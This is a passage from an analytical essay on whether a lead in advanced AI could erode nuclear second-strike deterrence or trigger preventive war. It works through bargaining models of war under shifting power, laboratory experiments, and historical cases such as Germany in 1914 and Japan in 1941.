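Here π is the chance that the strike succeeds, *D* is the damage from retaliation if it fails, and *I* is the cost of attacking. Suppose *D* is 1,000 and *I* is 10. If the strike has a 99 per cent chance of success, winning must be worth about 20 to justify attacking. But if a president thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the planners are wrong and the strike would fail, the overall chance of success drops to 89 per cent, and winning must be worth about 134, more than six times as much.

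That doubt would be hard to remove. Fearon cannot see how even a very advanced AI could reliably estimate the chance of success for an operation with thousands of uncertain steps and no realistic test. AI could improve the simulations, but nobody could check whether they had become more accurate. The leader could test some parts of the plan, for example by trying its ocean surveillance on its own submarines, but not whether everything would work together or whether the rival had prepared a deception.

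It may also be hard to judge how good the AI itself is. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that assessments of AI capabilities are imprecise and often wrong, and that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles. Two governments could therefore reach different conclusions about the same balance of power.

Leaders may also have moral objections. During the Cold War, planners expected fallout from even a successful strike to kill tens of millions of people. Pimpale argues that this restraint is weakening because accurate missiles could destroy silos with much smaller warheads. Citing Lieber and Press (2017), he suggests that deaths might fall to tens of thousands, a level states have accepted in ordinary wars. That estimate assumes the strike works. If it failed, retaliation could kill millions in the attacker's own cities, so smaller warheads would do little to reassure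 a leader who doubted the plan.

### Whether the rival would adapt in time

Fearon's argument depends heavily on the rival's ability to respond. He accepts that AI might weaken a rival's second-strike capability if the rival left its forces as they are, but he expects the rival to change them. A disarming strike is possible only if the leader can build what it needs faster than the rival can adapt. A later section covers how rivals might adapt and the dangers of their doing so.

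Pimpale estimates that a state with a sufficient lead in AI would need two to five years to overcome a nuclear-armed rival. The rival could respond, but the leader would have better AI for research and could counter each response more quickly. Faster research could also overtake slow programmes such as America's Columbia-class submarines. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that work on the first of these submarines began in 2020 and should finish in 2031.

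However, many countermeasures take much less time than building a new class of submarine. A state can build decoys or start moving its launchers more often within months. It would also have warning, because the leading state could hardly put 100,000 interceptors into orbit or fill the oceans with sensors in secret. Winter-Levy is more concerned that the leading state could suddenly get better at analyzing data it already collects, since a rival might not notice.

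The rival's own AI matters as well. A country seven months behind, as China has been on average, would have AI as good as the leader's present systems long before the leader finished a two-to-five-year building programme. The leader would have better AI by then, but the rival's would have improved too. For Pimpale's scenario to work against China, the gap would probably have to become much wider, as it does in Sytsma's explosion runs. Russia is more exposed because it has no comparable AI industry. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* similarly concludes that the United States probably could not undermine China's deterrent, and that small nuclear powers would be the easiest to disarm.

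### Prevailing without an attack

The leading state might get much of what it wanted without attacking. In Davidson's peaceful route to dominance, it outgrows everyone else. It could also draw its rival into an arms race that the rival could not afford, cut it off from trade, or demand one concession after another, a method that *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* calls salami-slicing. For example, the United States might build such a large advantage in conventional weapons, and spread such effective propaganda, that China's leaders would accept Taiwan's independence rather than fight.

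Salami-slicing works because no single concession seems worth a nuclear war. But the richer state cannot be sure which demand its rival will refuse. If each of ten demands carried a 3 per cent chance of nuclear escalation, the chance that at least one led to it would be about 26 per cent.

Fearon uses North Korea to show how little a richer state can force on a nuclear-armed one. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population, 7 per cent of America's and 2 per cent of China's, and its economy is tiny compared with any of theirs. Before nuclear weapons, he argues, it would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. Now its weapons make it quite secure against invasion, and its government has not given them up even though America has thousands more warheads. America's economy is a thousand times the size of North Korea's,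 a gap ten times the largest that Sytsma counts in his simulations.

Fearon explains this by comparing conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A poor state can outbid a rich one if it cares more about the outcome, and Kim Jong Un presumably cares more about staying in power than any foreign government cares about removing him.

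North Korea is an imperfect test of this argument. Nobody invaded it in the five decades between the Korean War and its first nuclear test in 2006. An alliance with China protected it, and so did its ability to bombard Seoul with conventional weapons, which Fearon acknowledges. Nuclear weapons have made it safer, but they cannot fully explain its survival. They have not made it rich or influential, and its dependence on trade with China gives Beijing some power over it.

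A state can also collapse with its nuclear arsenal intact, as the Soviet Union did in 1991, when it had more than 25,000 warheads. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* attributes part of the collapse to the cost of competing with a richer America, and suggests that Russia could collapse in a similar way if AI made its economy obsolete. Historians disagree about how much the arms race mattered compared with Soviet reforms, nationalist movements and the failures of central planning. The collapse did not give the United States lasting control over Russia, which inherited the weapons and invaded Ukraine in 2022 despite American opposition.

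Goldstein and Salib use the Ukraine war to show the limits of deterrence. American nuclear weapons did not stop the invasion, because the United States could not credibly threaten a nuclear war over Ukraine. They expect a state with a monopoly on AGI to win such proxy wars easily, even if its rivals' arsenals remained safe. If China won the race to AGI, the United States could still defend its own territory but might be unable to stop Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

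They argue more broadly that nuclear deterrence matters more than who gets AGI first. If deterrence survives, the winner will not rule the world, and if AGI threatens deterrence, states will take great risks to preserve their arsenals, which will put the world in grave danger whoever wins. The first conclusion depends on what ruling the world means. A state that won every proxy war and set the terms of world trade would fall short of Bostrom's complete domination, but it might have most of what it wanted.

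### Whether nuclear weapons ended the competition for advantage

Fearon's essay defends an older theory, the nuclear revolution. The theory's best-known advocate, the political scientist Robert Jervis, argued that once two states could each destroy the other in retaliation, neither had much to gain from a better arsenal. Critics reply that the superpowers never behaved as if this were true. In *The Revolution That Failed* (2020), Green argues that the United States kept looking for a nuclear advantage during the 1970s, even while negotiating arms-control treaties. Lieber and Press argue in *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020) that states keep competing because a secure arsenal is hard to build and they fear that a rival could make it vulnerable again.

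Governments evidently thought an advantage was worth paying for, but they may have been mistaken. Winter-Levy describes two views among nuclear experts. Most academics think that destroying 90 per cent of a large arsenal would achieve little, because the remaining 10 per cent could still devastate the attacker. China, with 600 warheads, would have 60 left. The other view, damage limitation, has long guided American policy. Its supporters see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing 20, and think that a state able to limit its losses can make more credible threats.

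Studies of past crises leave the question open. In 2013 the political scientist Matthew Kroenig found that states with more nuclear weapons than their opponents were more likely to get their way in a nuclear crisis. In a study published the same year, Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann examined more than 200 military threats and found that nuclear-armed states were no better than other states at forcing opponents to back down. If Kroenig is right, a richer state could benefit once it was able to destroy most of its rival's arsenal, long before it could destroy all of it. It would be most likely to win disputes that did not threaten its rival's survival.

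## Why a rational state might fight rather than decline

A state that expects its richer rival to win one dispute after another could accept its decline or fight while its chances are still good. But war is expensive even for the winner, so both states would do better to agree in advance on roughly the terms a war would produce.

### The puzzle of costly war

Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100. One has a 70 per cent chance of winning a war for all of it, and the war would cost each side 20. Fighting is then worth 50 to the stronger state and 10 to the weaker one, so both would prefer any division that gives the stronger state between 50 and 90. Fearon (1995) showed in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that such bargains exist under very broad conditions whenever war is costly to both sides.

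An explanation of why a state went to war therefore has to show what kept the two sides from finding a bargain. It is not enough that the state expected to gain, or that no world government could stop it. Fearon thought there were two convincing answers. One is private information. Each state knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other doesn't, and has a reason to bluff, so one of them may demand too much. The other is the commitment problem, in which a deal would suit both sides but one will later have reason to break it, and both know this.

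He was less convinced by a third answer, that states cannot divide some prizes. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, went further and argued that this too is really a commitment problem. Two states could always draw lots for an indivisible prize, with the same odds as war would give them but without the destruction. However, the loser might refuse to hand the prize over.

Fearon explains war during power shifts as a commitment problem. A rising state does not want a war while it is still weak, so it would gladly promise to be moderate later. But once it is strong, it will gain by demanding more, and no court can hold it to its promise. War can follow even if neither state is unusually aggressive and both agree exactly about how strong each is and will be. In Fearon's account, the declining state may not even expect an attack, but it fears the peace terms it will have to accept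 later.

### When the rising state cannot offer enough

Fearon's model shows how large a power shift must be to cause a war. Two states divide benefits worth 1 in each period. The rising state makes the offers, and the declining state can accept or fight. The declining state would win a war with probability *p* now and *p*′ from the next period on, and the winner takes all the benefits forever. War reduces the declining state's payoff by *c*. A benefit one period away is worth δ times as much as the same benefit today, so the whole stream of benefits is worth 1/(1 − δ).

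If the declining state fights now, it can expect

*p*/(1 − δ) − *c*

If it waits, the rising state will offer it just enough in later periods to match what it could then get by fighting, which is *p*′/(1 − δ) − *c*. The rising state can sweeten the deal by giving up the whole flow in the present period, but no more than that. The best peace the declining state can hope for is therefore worth

1 + δ(*p*′/(1 − δ) − *c*)

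War follows when the first expression is larger than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives

*p* − δ*p*′ > (1 − δ) + (1 − δ)²*c*

The left side is how much the declining state loses by waiting. The right side is what the rising state can give it immediately, plus what the declining state avoids losing by not fighting now.

Suppose δ is 0.9, which makes the whole flow worth 10, and the declining state has a 70 per cent chance of winning today. If war costs the state 5 and its chance of winning is about to fall to 50 per cent, the left side is 0.25 and the right side is 0.15, so it fights. If its chance is about to fall only to 65 per cent, the left side is 0.115, so it accepts peace. The state fights if its chance is about to fall below roughly 61 per cent.

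| Chance of winning next period | Cost of war | Value of fighting now | Best peace on offer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 5 | 2 | 2.35 | Peace |
| 50% | 5 | 2 | 1 | War |
| 50% | 6 | 1 | 1 | Peace, just |
| 50% | 7 | 0 | 1 | Peace |

With the larger fall, peace returns once the cost of war reaches 6. The inequality alone would give 15, but it is valid only up to a cost of 5. Above that, it relies on the rising state later being able to take more than the whole flow, which is impossible.

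The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. Suppose the chance of winning still falls from 70 to 50 per cent, but in four steps of five points each. The rising state can then keep the peace by giving its rival 65 per cent of the flow in the first period, 60 in the second, 55 in the third, 50 in the fourth and nothing after that. These shares are worth 2 today, the same as the declining state could expect from war. When the whole fall comes at once, the rising state has only one period in which to compensate its rival, and even that period's entire flow is too little.

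Patience makes war more likely, although people usually expect leaders who care about the future to be more cautious. If δ rises to 0.95, the whole flow is worth 20. Even if the cost of war doubles to 10, the smaller fall to 65 per cent now causes a war, because fighting is worth 4 and the best peace is worth only 3.85. A patient state cares more about the many later periods in which it will be weak, so a single generous payment today does less to compensate it.

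### What nuclear weapons change

In the example, no loss of power can cause war once war costs 6 or more. Even if the declining state's chance of winning were about to drop to zero, it would get at least 1 from peace and at most 1 from war. A nuclear war could easily cost more than everything the two states are dividing, so a state that was sure its rival would retaliate would have no reason to start one just to avoid decline.

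That conclusion is weaker than it looks, because a state might start a smaller war and accept some risk that it becomes nuclear. Suppose a nuclear war would mean a loss of 100, ten times the value of the whole flow, and a limited war would cause no loss unless it escalated. If the declining state puts the risk of escalation at 5 per cent, its expected loss from the limited war is 5, and in the example it fights. It would not fight if it put the risk at 7 per cent, and nobody can estimate such a risk to within two percentage points.

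An expected rise in the cost of war can also lead a state to fight now, even if neither economy has grown. Suppose a state's chance of winning would stay at 70 per cent, but war would cost it 2 now and 7 next period because its rival is about to acquire a nuclear arsenal that the state could not destroy. Fighting is worth 5 now and nothing next period, and the rival can offer only 1, so the state fights.

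In Fearon's 1995 model, a state about to lose its own deterrent gives in and eventually gets nothing, because its rival can still retaliate and an all-out war now would be ruinous. This is probably too pessimistic, since the model allows only acquiescence or war. A weak state that cares more than its rival about the outcome might keep a good deal by threatening a small chance of disaster.

### Who benefits from avoiding war

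The model also gives the rising state all the bargaining power by letting it make every offer, so the rising state keeps everything the two sides save by not fighting. Suppose instead that the declining state made the offers, with its chance of winning still about to fall from 70 to 50 per cent and war still costing it 5. From the next period on, it could keep at least half the flow, because the rising state would have only an even chance of winning a war for all of it. Peace would be worth at least 5.5 to the declining state, compared with 2 for war. It would fight only if war cost it less than 1.5, rather than less than 6 when the rising state makes the offers.

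Powell found a condition that does not depend on who makes the offers. Let *B* be the value of the whole flow, and let *M*₁ and *M*₂ be what the rising and declining states could each guarantee themselves by fighting. War follows when

δ*M*₁(next period) − *M*₁(now) > *B* − [*M*₁(now) + *M*₂(now)]

The bargaining surplus is what remains of the value of the flow of benefits the two states are dividing after each has received what it could get by fighting. If the power shift over one period is larger than this surplus, even the most generous promise that the rising state would later keep is too small to make peace better than war for the declining state.

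The condition becomes much simpler if war destroys a fraction *d* of the flow and both states are very patient. If the rising state's chance of winning is about to increase by Δ, war follows when

Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*

If war destroys 10 per cent of the flow, the shift has to be more than 11 percentage points. If war destroys 30 per cent, it has to be more than 43 points. If war destroys half or more, no shift is large enough, since a chance of winning cannot rise by more than 100 points.

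Powell also showed that the same logic covers preemptive war. A state that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to strike first, which is itself a power shift. If striking first raises a state's chance of winning by *f* and being struck first lowers it by *f*, war follows between patient states when 2*f*(1 − *d*) > *d*. With 10 per cent destruction (*d* = 0.1), an advantage of about six percentage points each way is enough. Preventive and preemptive motives can therefore add up, leaving a declining state with vulnerable forces less room for a bargain than a state with either problem alone.

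### Slow decline

Colin Krainin argued in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (2017) that shifts too small to cause war in any one period can still cause it if they last long enough. His argument applies to slow economic shifts, which seem harmless under Powell's condition because it compares one period with the next.

A declining state might rationally fight because its rising rival can take whatever it offers for some years and then fight when much stronger. Any peaceful settlement must leave the rising state at least as well off as waiting to fight would, which limits how much it can credibly promise the declining state.

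Suppose both states discount the future by 2 per cent a year, war destroys 10 per cent of the flow of benefits, and the declining state has a 70 per cent chance of winning. If that chance fell by 12 points in a single year, war would follow. If it fell by two points a year, each year's change would be far too small to cause war on its own, but the declining state would prefer to fight at the start if the decline was going to continue for 11 years or more. The slower decline has to be larger overall, 22 points instead of 12, because the rising state values distant gains less. For states that hardly discount the future, only the total shift matters.

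Economic growth fits Krainin's assumptions better than an arms programme does, because it is gradual and can continue for decades. The table applies the condition for very patient states to a ten-year shift, on the crude assumption that a state's chance of winning equals its share of the two countries' combined output and that the two start with equal output.

| Pace of the shift | Rising state's chance after ten years | War follows if it would destroy less than |
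|---|---|---|
| Germany against Britain, 1870–1913 (0.9% a year) | 52% | 2% |
| China against the United States since 1990 (6% a year) | 64% | 12% |
| 30% growth against 3% growth | 91% | 29% |

Even a tenfold shift in a decade would make war unavoidable only if the war destroyed less than about three-tenths of what the two states were dividing. A more destructive war could still happen if the rising state had most of the bargaining power, as the earlier example shows. But a state needs years to turn new wealth into armed force, and that wealth may not much change the expected result of a war against a rival with a secure nuclear arsenal. The shifts in the table are therefore probably too large.

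Krainin's argument also assumes that a government foresees its decline many years ahead and believes the forecast. This is a strong assumption, given that economists disagreed widely even about the size of the Soviet economy. A declining state that thinks its rival is as likely as not to stagnate has good reason to wait.

Unlike an arms programme, growth also enlarges the total that the two states can divide, which the model leaves out. A rising state therefore has more to share, and both states have more to lose from war. This would help prevent war if the rising state could pay in advance, perhaps by borrowing against its future income. If it can only promise to share its wealth later, the declining state has no more reason to believe that promise than any other.

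### Bargaining over power itself

In these models, the states can bargain only over benefits, such as territory, and have no control over the power shift. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asked why the rising state does not agree to limit its power. In the first worked example, it could prevent the war by limiting its forces so that its rival's chance of winning fell to 62 per cent rather than 50. It would have to accept less later but would avoid being attacked now.

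In each period of Chadefaux's two-period model, a state proposes how to divide both the territory and the military resources that determine who would win a war in the next period. He proved that war never happens in this model, however large or fast the shift in power would otherwise have been. Giving up military resources is easier to believe than a promise to behave well, because a state cannot use ships it has scrapped.

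He also suggested that such restraint is more common than it appears, because a state that expects a build-up to provoke its rivals may never begin one. His example is Choiseul, an eighteenth-century French minister who kept the French navy at about two-thirds the size of Britain's to avoid alarming the British. The claim is plausible but hard to test, because it is difficult to tell whether a state avoided a build-up for this reason or never wanted one.

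Chadefaux's result depends on keeping military resources separate from the things a state values for their own sake. A state gets nothing from a cannon except power, so it can give up cannons with fairly little loss. Economic growth brings both power and a better life, and Chadefaux doubts that China would slow its growth to reassure its neighbours. When he made the same territory provide both benefits and power, war became possible again. War occurred when a small change in territory had a large effect on the chance of winning and the two states valued the future differently. The danger arose when the declining state was patient and the rising state was impatient, because the rising state would not make large sacrifices now for later gains.

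A rising state could still grow rich and limit only its armed forces, as Japan did for decades after the Second World War. How much this reassures a rival depends on how long the state would need to rearm. The rival has plenty of warning if new weapons take as long to develop as the F-35 did. But if automated factories could produce large numbers of weapons within months, the rival could infer little from a small army about how strong the state might be next year.

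Other countries complicate the bargain further. Using a three-state model, Chadefaux showed that a rising state may prefer war to disarmament because the forces it gives up to satisfy one rival would also have protected it from another. China, for instance, could hardly cut its forces to reassure the United States without becoming weaker against India. Domestic politics can also prevent a deal. A would-be assassin shot the Japanese prime minister Hamaguchi in 1930, after he had signed a naval treaty that many on the Japanese right saw as a betrayal. Even a sincere government cannot guarantee that its successors will respect the limits it accepts.

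### Power shifts that a state chooses

Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro (2014) argue in *Known Unknowns* that most large and rapid power shifts come from decisions to arm, and that a state will not decide to arm if it knows this will get it attacked. The threat of preventive war should therefore deter such shifts, as long as the declining state can see what its rival is doing.

In the first worked example, the rising state has no reason to openly start a programme that would make the chances even. If it did, its rival would attack, and the rising state could expect benefits worth at most 3. If it leaves the balance at 70 to 30, it can offer its rival just enough to prevent war and keep benefits worth 8.

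Secrecy changes this, because a state that can arm unseen may hope to finish before its rival can respond, and a rival that knows this may attack on suspicion alone. Suppose the rising state offers the whole flow for one period as a gesture of goodwill. Peace is then worth 2.8 to the declining state if there is no secret programme and 1 if there is one, while war is worth 2. The declining state attacks if it thinks the chance of a secret programme is more than about 44 per cent. It may therefore attack a state that is not arming, as Debs and Monteiro illustrate with the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. They argue that the commitment problem is dangerous mainly when combined with poor information.

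An arms programme fits these assumptions much better than economic growth does. Governments can choose policies that help growth, but they cannot start it at will as they can a missile programme, and hardly any would give it up because a rival objected. The threat of war is therefore unlikely to deter growth. Growth is also hard to hide, so a rival is less likely to attack a state that is not growing by mistake. If growth alone did create a large enough shift in power, the older argument of Fearon and Powell would apply instead of Debs and Monteiro's reason for expecting peace.

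A national effort to build advanced AI falls in between. A government can decide to pursue it, and outsiders can see the largest data centres by satellite, but they cannot easily tell how good a laboratory's unreleased models are or whether AI has begun to speed up the laboratory's research. If the power shift came mainly from software, Debs and Monteiro's model might describe the situation better than any theory of economic growth.

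### Other reasons to fight while declining

Powell describes two further reasons for war that do not depend on a sudden shift in power between states. One is the cost of deterrence. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the expense of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might "drive us to war".

Suppose a state has an income of 1 per period and must spend some of it on deterrence for ever. It could instead fight a war that costs 1 and, if it won, never have to arm again. If it lost, it would have nothing. With a discount factor δ of 0.9 and a 90 per cent chance of winning, war is better once deterrence takes more than 20 per cent of its income. With a 70 per cent chance, the threshold is 40 per cent. A declining state that has to match a much richer rival might have to spend that much, but by then its chance of winning would probably have fallen too.

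The other reason is that a government's interests differ from its country's. Decline may threaten a government's hold on power, and winning a war might preserve that hold. Suppose the ruling faction has an even chance of staying in power without a war and a 90 per cent chance if it wins one. Whichever faction rules gets 80 per cent of the country's benefits, and the other gets 20 per cent. If the country has a 70 per cent chance of victory and war would destroy less than about 25 per cent of what is at stake, the ruling faction prefers war to any deal its rival would accept. A leader who cared about the whole country would take a deal.

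### Laboratory tests

These theories are hard to test on real wars because historians can seldom separate a commitment problem from other factors. Experiments can isolate it. In *Rationalist Experiments on War*, Kai Quek (2017) had people bargain for money in games with and without a commitment problem and with and without private information. The commitment problem sharply increased conflict. When power was shifting, private information made no significant difference.

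*Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) uses a simpler game with two stages and a prize worth 1 in each. A rising player offers a share of the prize, and a declining player accepts or fights. Whoever wins a fight takes both prizes, including any share already agreed, and each player pays the cost of fighting. The declining player is more likely to win a fight in the first stage but more likely to lose one in the second.

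The rising player can offer at most 1 in the first stage. A declining player who already has that much would gain nothing by fighting in the second stage, so the rising player will offer nothing more. Peace is therefore worth at most 1, and theory predicts war whenever fighting immediately is worth more than 1. For example, if fighting has a cost of 0.3, it is worth 1.3 with an 80 per cent chance of winning both prizes, but only 0.9 with a 60 per cent chance, in which case there should be peace.

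Only the declining player could start a fight. Abbink and his co-authors designed the game this way to separate prevention from preemption, in which a player attacks out of fear of being attacked.

| Change to the game | Effect on preventive wars |
|---|---|
| Smaller power shift | Fewer |
| Rising player can commit to its second offer | Fewer |
| Players can exchange messages before each round | Fewer |
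| Same two players meet repeatedly | Fewer |
| Fighting costs much more | Almost none when the rising player's first offer is as large as possible |
| Fighting costs less | More |

The effects were in the direction that theory predicts, but much smaller than predicted. In theory, players who face a large power shift should always fight, and those who face a small one, or whose rival can commit, should never fight. Abbink and colleagues note that people in other bargaining experiments often cooperate, and sometimes fight, when theory predicts they won't. The effect of messages is especially hard to reconcile with the simple model, because a promise that nobody can enforce shouldn't change what players do. Apparently some players believed such promises, or kept them.

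The experiments also support the result about patience. Abbink and his co-authors cite an earlier experiment in which the political scientist Dustin Tingley found more preventive wars when players had more reason to care about later rounds.

The experiments are a limited guide to how states behave because the players risked money rather than cities and did not have to answer to generals or voters. The result for high fighting costs is consistent with the argument that nuclear weapons discourage preventive war, but it also depended on a generous first offer. Neither the theory nor the experiments suggest that a rising state could safely offer little and rely on its rival's fear of war.

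## What the historical record shows about power shifts and war

Governments have dealt with rising and falling rivals for centuries. Political scientists have drawn very different lessons from this history, and they disagree even about whether the rising or the declining side tends to start the war.

### Which state attacks, and when

The best-known account, power transition theory, goes back to a 1958 textbook by A. F. K. Organski. He thought peace was most secure when one dominant state was far stronger than the rest and had shaped the international order to suit itself and its friends. In his view, the risk of war rose when a second state approached parity and disliked that order. His followers set the threshold for parity at 80 per cent of the dominant state's power.

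Power transition theorists have had trouble saying when the challenger attacks. Organski first expected it to attack before overtaking the dominant state. In *The War Ledger* (1980), he and Jacek Kugler concluded that it attacks afterwards. A 2000 survey by members of the same school reported that the risk of war rises before the overtaking and falls once it is over. Levy calls the question unresolved in *Roundtable XII-2* (DiCicco, Chong and colleagues, 2020), a set of reviews of a book by Steve Chan, a critic of the theory. Levy also doubts the logic of an early attack, since a rising state would be stronger if it waited. He adds that a dominant state that saw this coming might attack first.

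Robert Gilpin set out a related theory in *The Theory of Hegemonic War* (Gilpin, 1988). States grow at different rates, but territory, influence and prestige change hands more slowly, so in time they reflect a balance of power that no longer exists. The dominant state could in principle give up influence until its influence matched its power again. According to Russia in Global Affairs, this rarely works, partly because the challenger's demands often threaten the security of the dominant state or its allies. Scholars disagree about which state Gilpin expects to attack. Some read him as predicting an attack by the rising state, while Levy counts preventive war by the dominant state as central to his theory.

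Dale Copeland argues in *The Origins of Major War* (2000) that the state most likely to attack is one that is militarily dominant but declining. How strong it must be depends on the number of great powers. If there are several, a state that attacks one may have to fight the others too, so it needs clear superiority. If there are only two, it may attack when they are roughly equal, and sometimes even when it is weaker. War becomes more likely as decline looks deeper and more inevitable. A state with a strong army but a smaller economy than its rival's has the most reason to be pessimistic, because it cannot keep up an arms race for long.

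In classical balance-of-power theory, a state that is much stronger than the others is more likely to attack because it expects to win easily, while a rough balance keeps the peace. Copeland objects that two evenly matched alliances went to war in 1914. Sparta and Athens, Rome and Carthage, and France and the Habsburgs also fought when they were about equal.

Most of this work concerns a challenger that is catching up. The last column of the table extends each theory to a case its supporters seldom discuss, in which AI makes the leading economy pull further ahead.

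| Theory | Who starts the war | When | If the leader pulls further ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power transition (Organski and Kugler) | A dissatisfied challenger | Near parity | War becomes less likely as the gap grows |
| Hegemonic war (Gilpin) | Either side | When influence no longer matches power | The follower has more influence than its power can support, and the leader demands some of it |
| Dynamic differentials (Copeland) | A strong state that expects deep decline | Before its military strength is gone | If there are only two great powers, the follower may attack early |
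| Balance of power | The strongest state | When nobody can match it | The leader is the likeliest attacker, unless others unite against it |

Copeland's theory and power transition theory differ most on the first few years after two economies begin to diverge. In the earlier example of two air forces, the follower's fleet still equalled the leader's for the first five years. Copeland's theory predicts that those years are the most dangerous, because the follower can foresee its decline and still has the means to fight, while power transition theory implies that the risk of war should fall during them.

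Whether China has reached parity with the United States depends on the measure. At market exchange rates, China's economy peaked at about 76 per cent of America's in 2021, just short of the threshold for parity, and the ratio has since fallen. At purchasing power parity, China overtook the United States in the mid-2010s without a war. J. Patrick Rhamey, who defends power transition theory in the roundtable, notes that the composite index of capabilities put China ahead as early as the late 1990s. He thinks such measures miss how well a government can use its country's resources.

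Other states might also unite against a leader that moved far ahead. Levy cites his research with William Thompson, which found that over the last five centuries European great powers generally formed coalitions against a state that threatened to dominate the continent, but rarely against the leading naval and trading power. A country far ahead in AI might resemble either, depending on whether its neighbours feared for their territory.

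### What the counts of wars show

Organski and Kugler tested their theory on 20 observations of pairs of leading states since 1860. In ten of them one state was overtaking the other, and five of those ended in war. None of the other ten ended in war, including four in which one state was clearly stronger. If overtaking made no difference, the chance of all five wars falling in the ten overtaking cases would be less than 2 per cent.

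But the observations were not independent, because a state that entered a world war fought several rivals at once. All the fighting took place in four wars: the two world wars, the Franco-Prussian War of 1870 and the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Levy agrees with Chan that the last two do not belong in the test, because none of the states involved wanted to challenge Britain or the global order. He also thinks Germany was mainly concerned about Russia in 1914, rather than Britain. The four unequal pairs are also very weak evidence that a wide gap is safe.

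The political scientist Graham Allison popularized the subject with the phrase "Thucydides's Trap", which comes from the Greek historian's remark that Sparta's fear of a rising Athens made war inevitable. Defense Priorities' *War is a choice, not a trap* (2022) prefers a translation in which fear forced the Spartans into war. The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* lists Allison's 16 cases since the late fifteenth century in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one. Twelve ended in war.

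In some cases the ruling power attacked first, and in others the rising power did. In 1521, the ruling power, France, pushed its allies to invade the lands of the rising Habsburgs. In 1630, the rising power, Sweden, attacked the Habsburgs. Its king saw their plan for a Baltic fleet as a threat. Only the first case fits a theory of preventive war well, but both count equally towards the 12 wars.

Hanania's *The "Thucydides Trap" Does Not Explain Geopolitics* criticizes Allison's argument for unclear definitions, omitted causes and selection bias. Allison's inclusion of Japan and the United States in 1941 shows the problem with definitions. Richard Ned Lebow and Daniel Tompkins, writing in Washington Monthly (2016), call including this case ludicrous because Japan's GDP was one-eleventh of America's. Maddison's figures put the ratio nearer one-fifth, but that was still far too little for Japan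 to displace the United States.

*Harvard v NYU* compares Allison's list with a New York University replication that found 21 cases. Excluding three mainly dynastic or religious cases leaves the replication with 12 wars in 18 cases, or 67 per cent. The same filter leaves Allison's list with ten wars in 14 cases, or 71 per cent. The results are close, but the samples are small. Even if Allison's full list of 16 cases were a random sample, its 12 wars would be compatible with a true rate from about 48 to 93 per cent.

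A bigger problem is that neither list includes great powers whose relative strength was stable, so we cannot tell whether those powers fought less often. They may have fought at least as often. Levy (2017), in *War and Peace*, puts the average at one great-power war per decade over the past five centuries. A 50-year rivalry would overlap with about five such wars, and two leading powers could easily end up on opposite sides of one of them, whatever their growth rates.

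Lebow and Valentino (2009), in *Lost in transition*, reject power transition theory almost entirely. They find that power transitions are rare, usually peaceful, seldom produced by differences in economic growth, and more often the result of wars than the cause. Lebow's dataset covers 94 wars since 1648 with a great or rising power on each side, and he classifies none of them as a power transition war. That classification depends heavily on his view that hardly any state has ever been dominant enough to count as a hegemon. Rhamey replies that the theory predicts only that parity makes war more likely, which he says the research consistently confirms. Lebow's dataset cannot settle whether that prediction is right, because it includes only wars.

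Lebow argues that dominant and rising powers rarely fight each other but often attack great powers in decline. France attacked a declining Spain in the seventeenth century, Russia attacked the Ottoman Empire in the eighteenth, and the United States attacked Spain in 1898. If one power pulls ahead, a follower might therefore be the target of a war it did not start.

*Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (Bell and Johnson, 2015) comes closest to testing the bargaining theory of preventive war. The theory concerns what leaders expected, but earlier studies mostly looked at how power had actually changed. Bell and Johnson built a statistical model to forecast each state's future power and found that other states were more likely to attack those forecast to grow stronger.

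This is better evidence than a list of famous rivalries because it includes states that stayed at peace, though it still relies on a model's forecasts rather than the leaders' own. War between any two states is very rare, so even if an expected power shift doubled the yearly risk from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000, almost all such shifts would still pass without war.

### Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941

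German leaders talked about decline before the First World War. In the spring of 1914 the chief of the general staff, Helmuth von Moltke, told the foreign secretary that Russia would finish rearming within two or three years and that Germany should fight before then, according to the foreign secretary's later account. In July the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, told his secretary that the future belonged to Russia.

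German leaders feared a military shift more than an economic one. On Maddison's figures, Germany's economy had grown slightly faster than Russia's since 1870. But Germany's war plan relied on defeating France before Russia could mobilise, and new Russian railways would soon make that impossible. Levy stresses that the Germans feared a war against France and Russia together, but not one against Russia alone.

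Scholars disagree about how far this fear caused the war. Copeland thinks German leaders wanted a major war while they could still win it. Lebow and Tompkins call the war a miscalculation, since Berlin and Vienna expected Russia to stand aside when Austria-Hungary attacked Serbia. Germany had also passed up a better opportunity in 1905, when revolution and defeat by Japan had weakened Russia. A middle position seems most plausible, in which German leaders would have been content with a diplomatic victory but accepted a high risk of war because they thought a later war would be worse. Their forecast was wrong, since the Russian state collapsed in 1917, the year they had feared, though the war itself was partly responsible.

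Japan in 1941 is the closest historical match to a follower that sees a much richer leader pulling away. In 1940 the US Congress approved a huge expansion of its navy. The Japanese navy had about 70 per cent of the American fleet's strength in late 1941, and its planners expected that to fall to about 30 per cent by 1944. In the summer of 1941 the United States cut off the oil on which Japan depended, and Japan had reserves for two years at most.

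Copeland's later theory of trade expectations fits this well. He argues that states that depend on trade stay peaceful while they expect it to continue, and become dangerous when they expect a rival to cut them off. McAllister, Fordham and colleagues (2016), in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11*, discuss his evidence, which comes from 40 periods of great-power crisis and war between 1790 and 1991. He claims support in 86.7 per cent of the cases. That figure matches 26 cases out of 30 but no whole number out of 40, so it presumably leaves out cases in which trade played no part.

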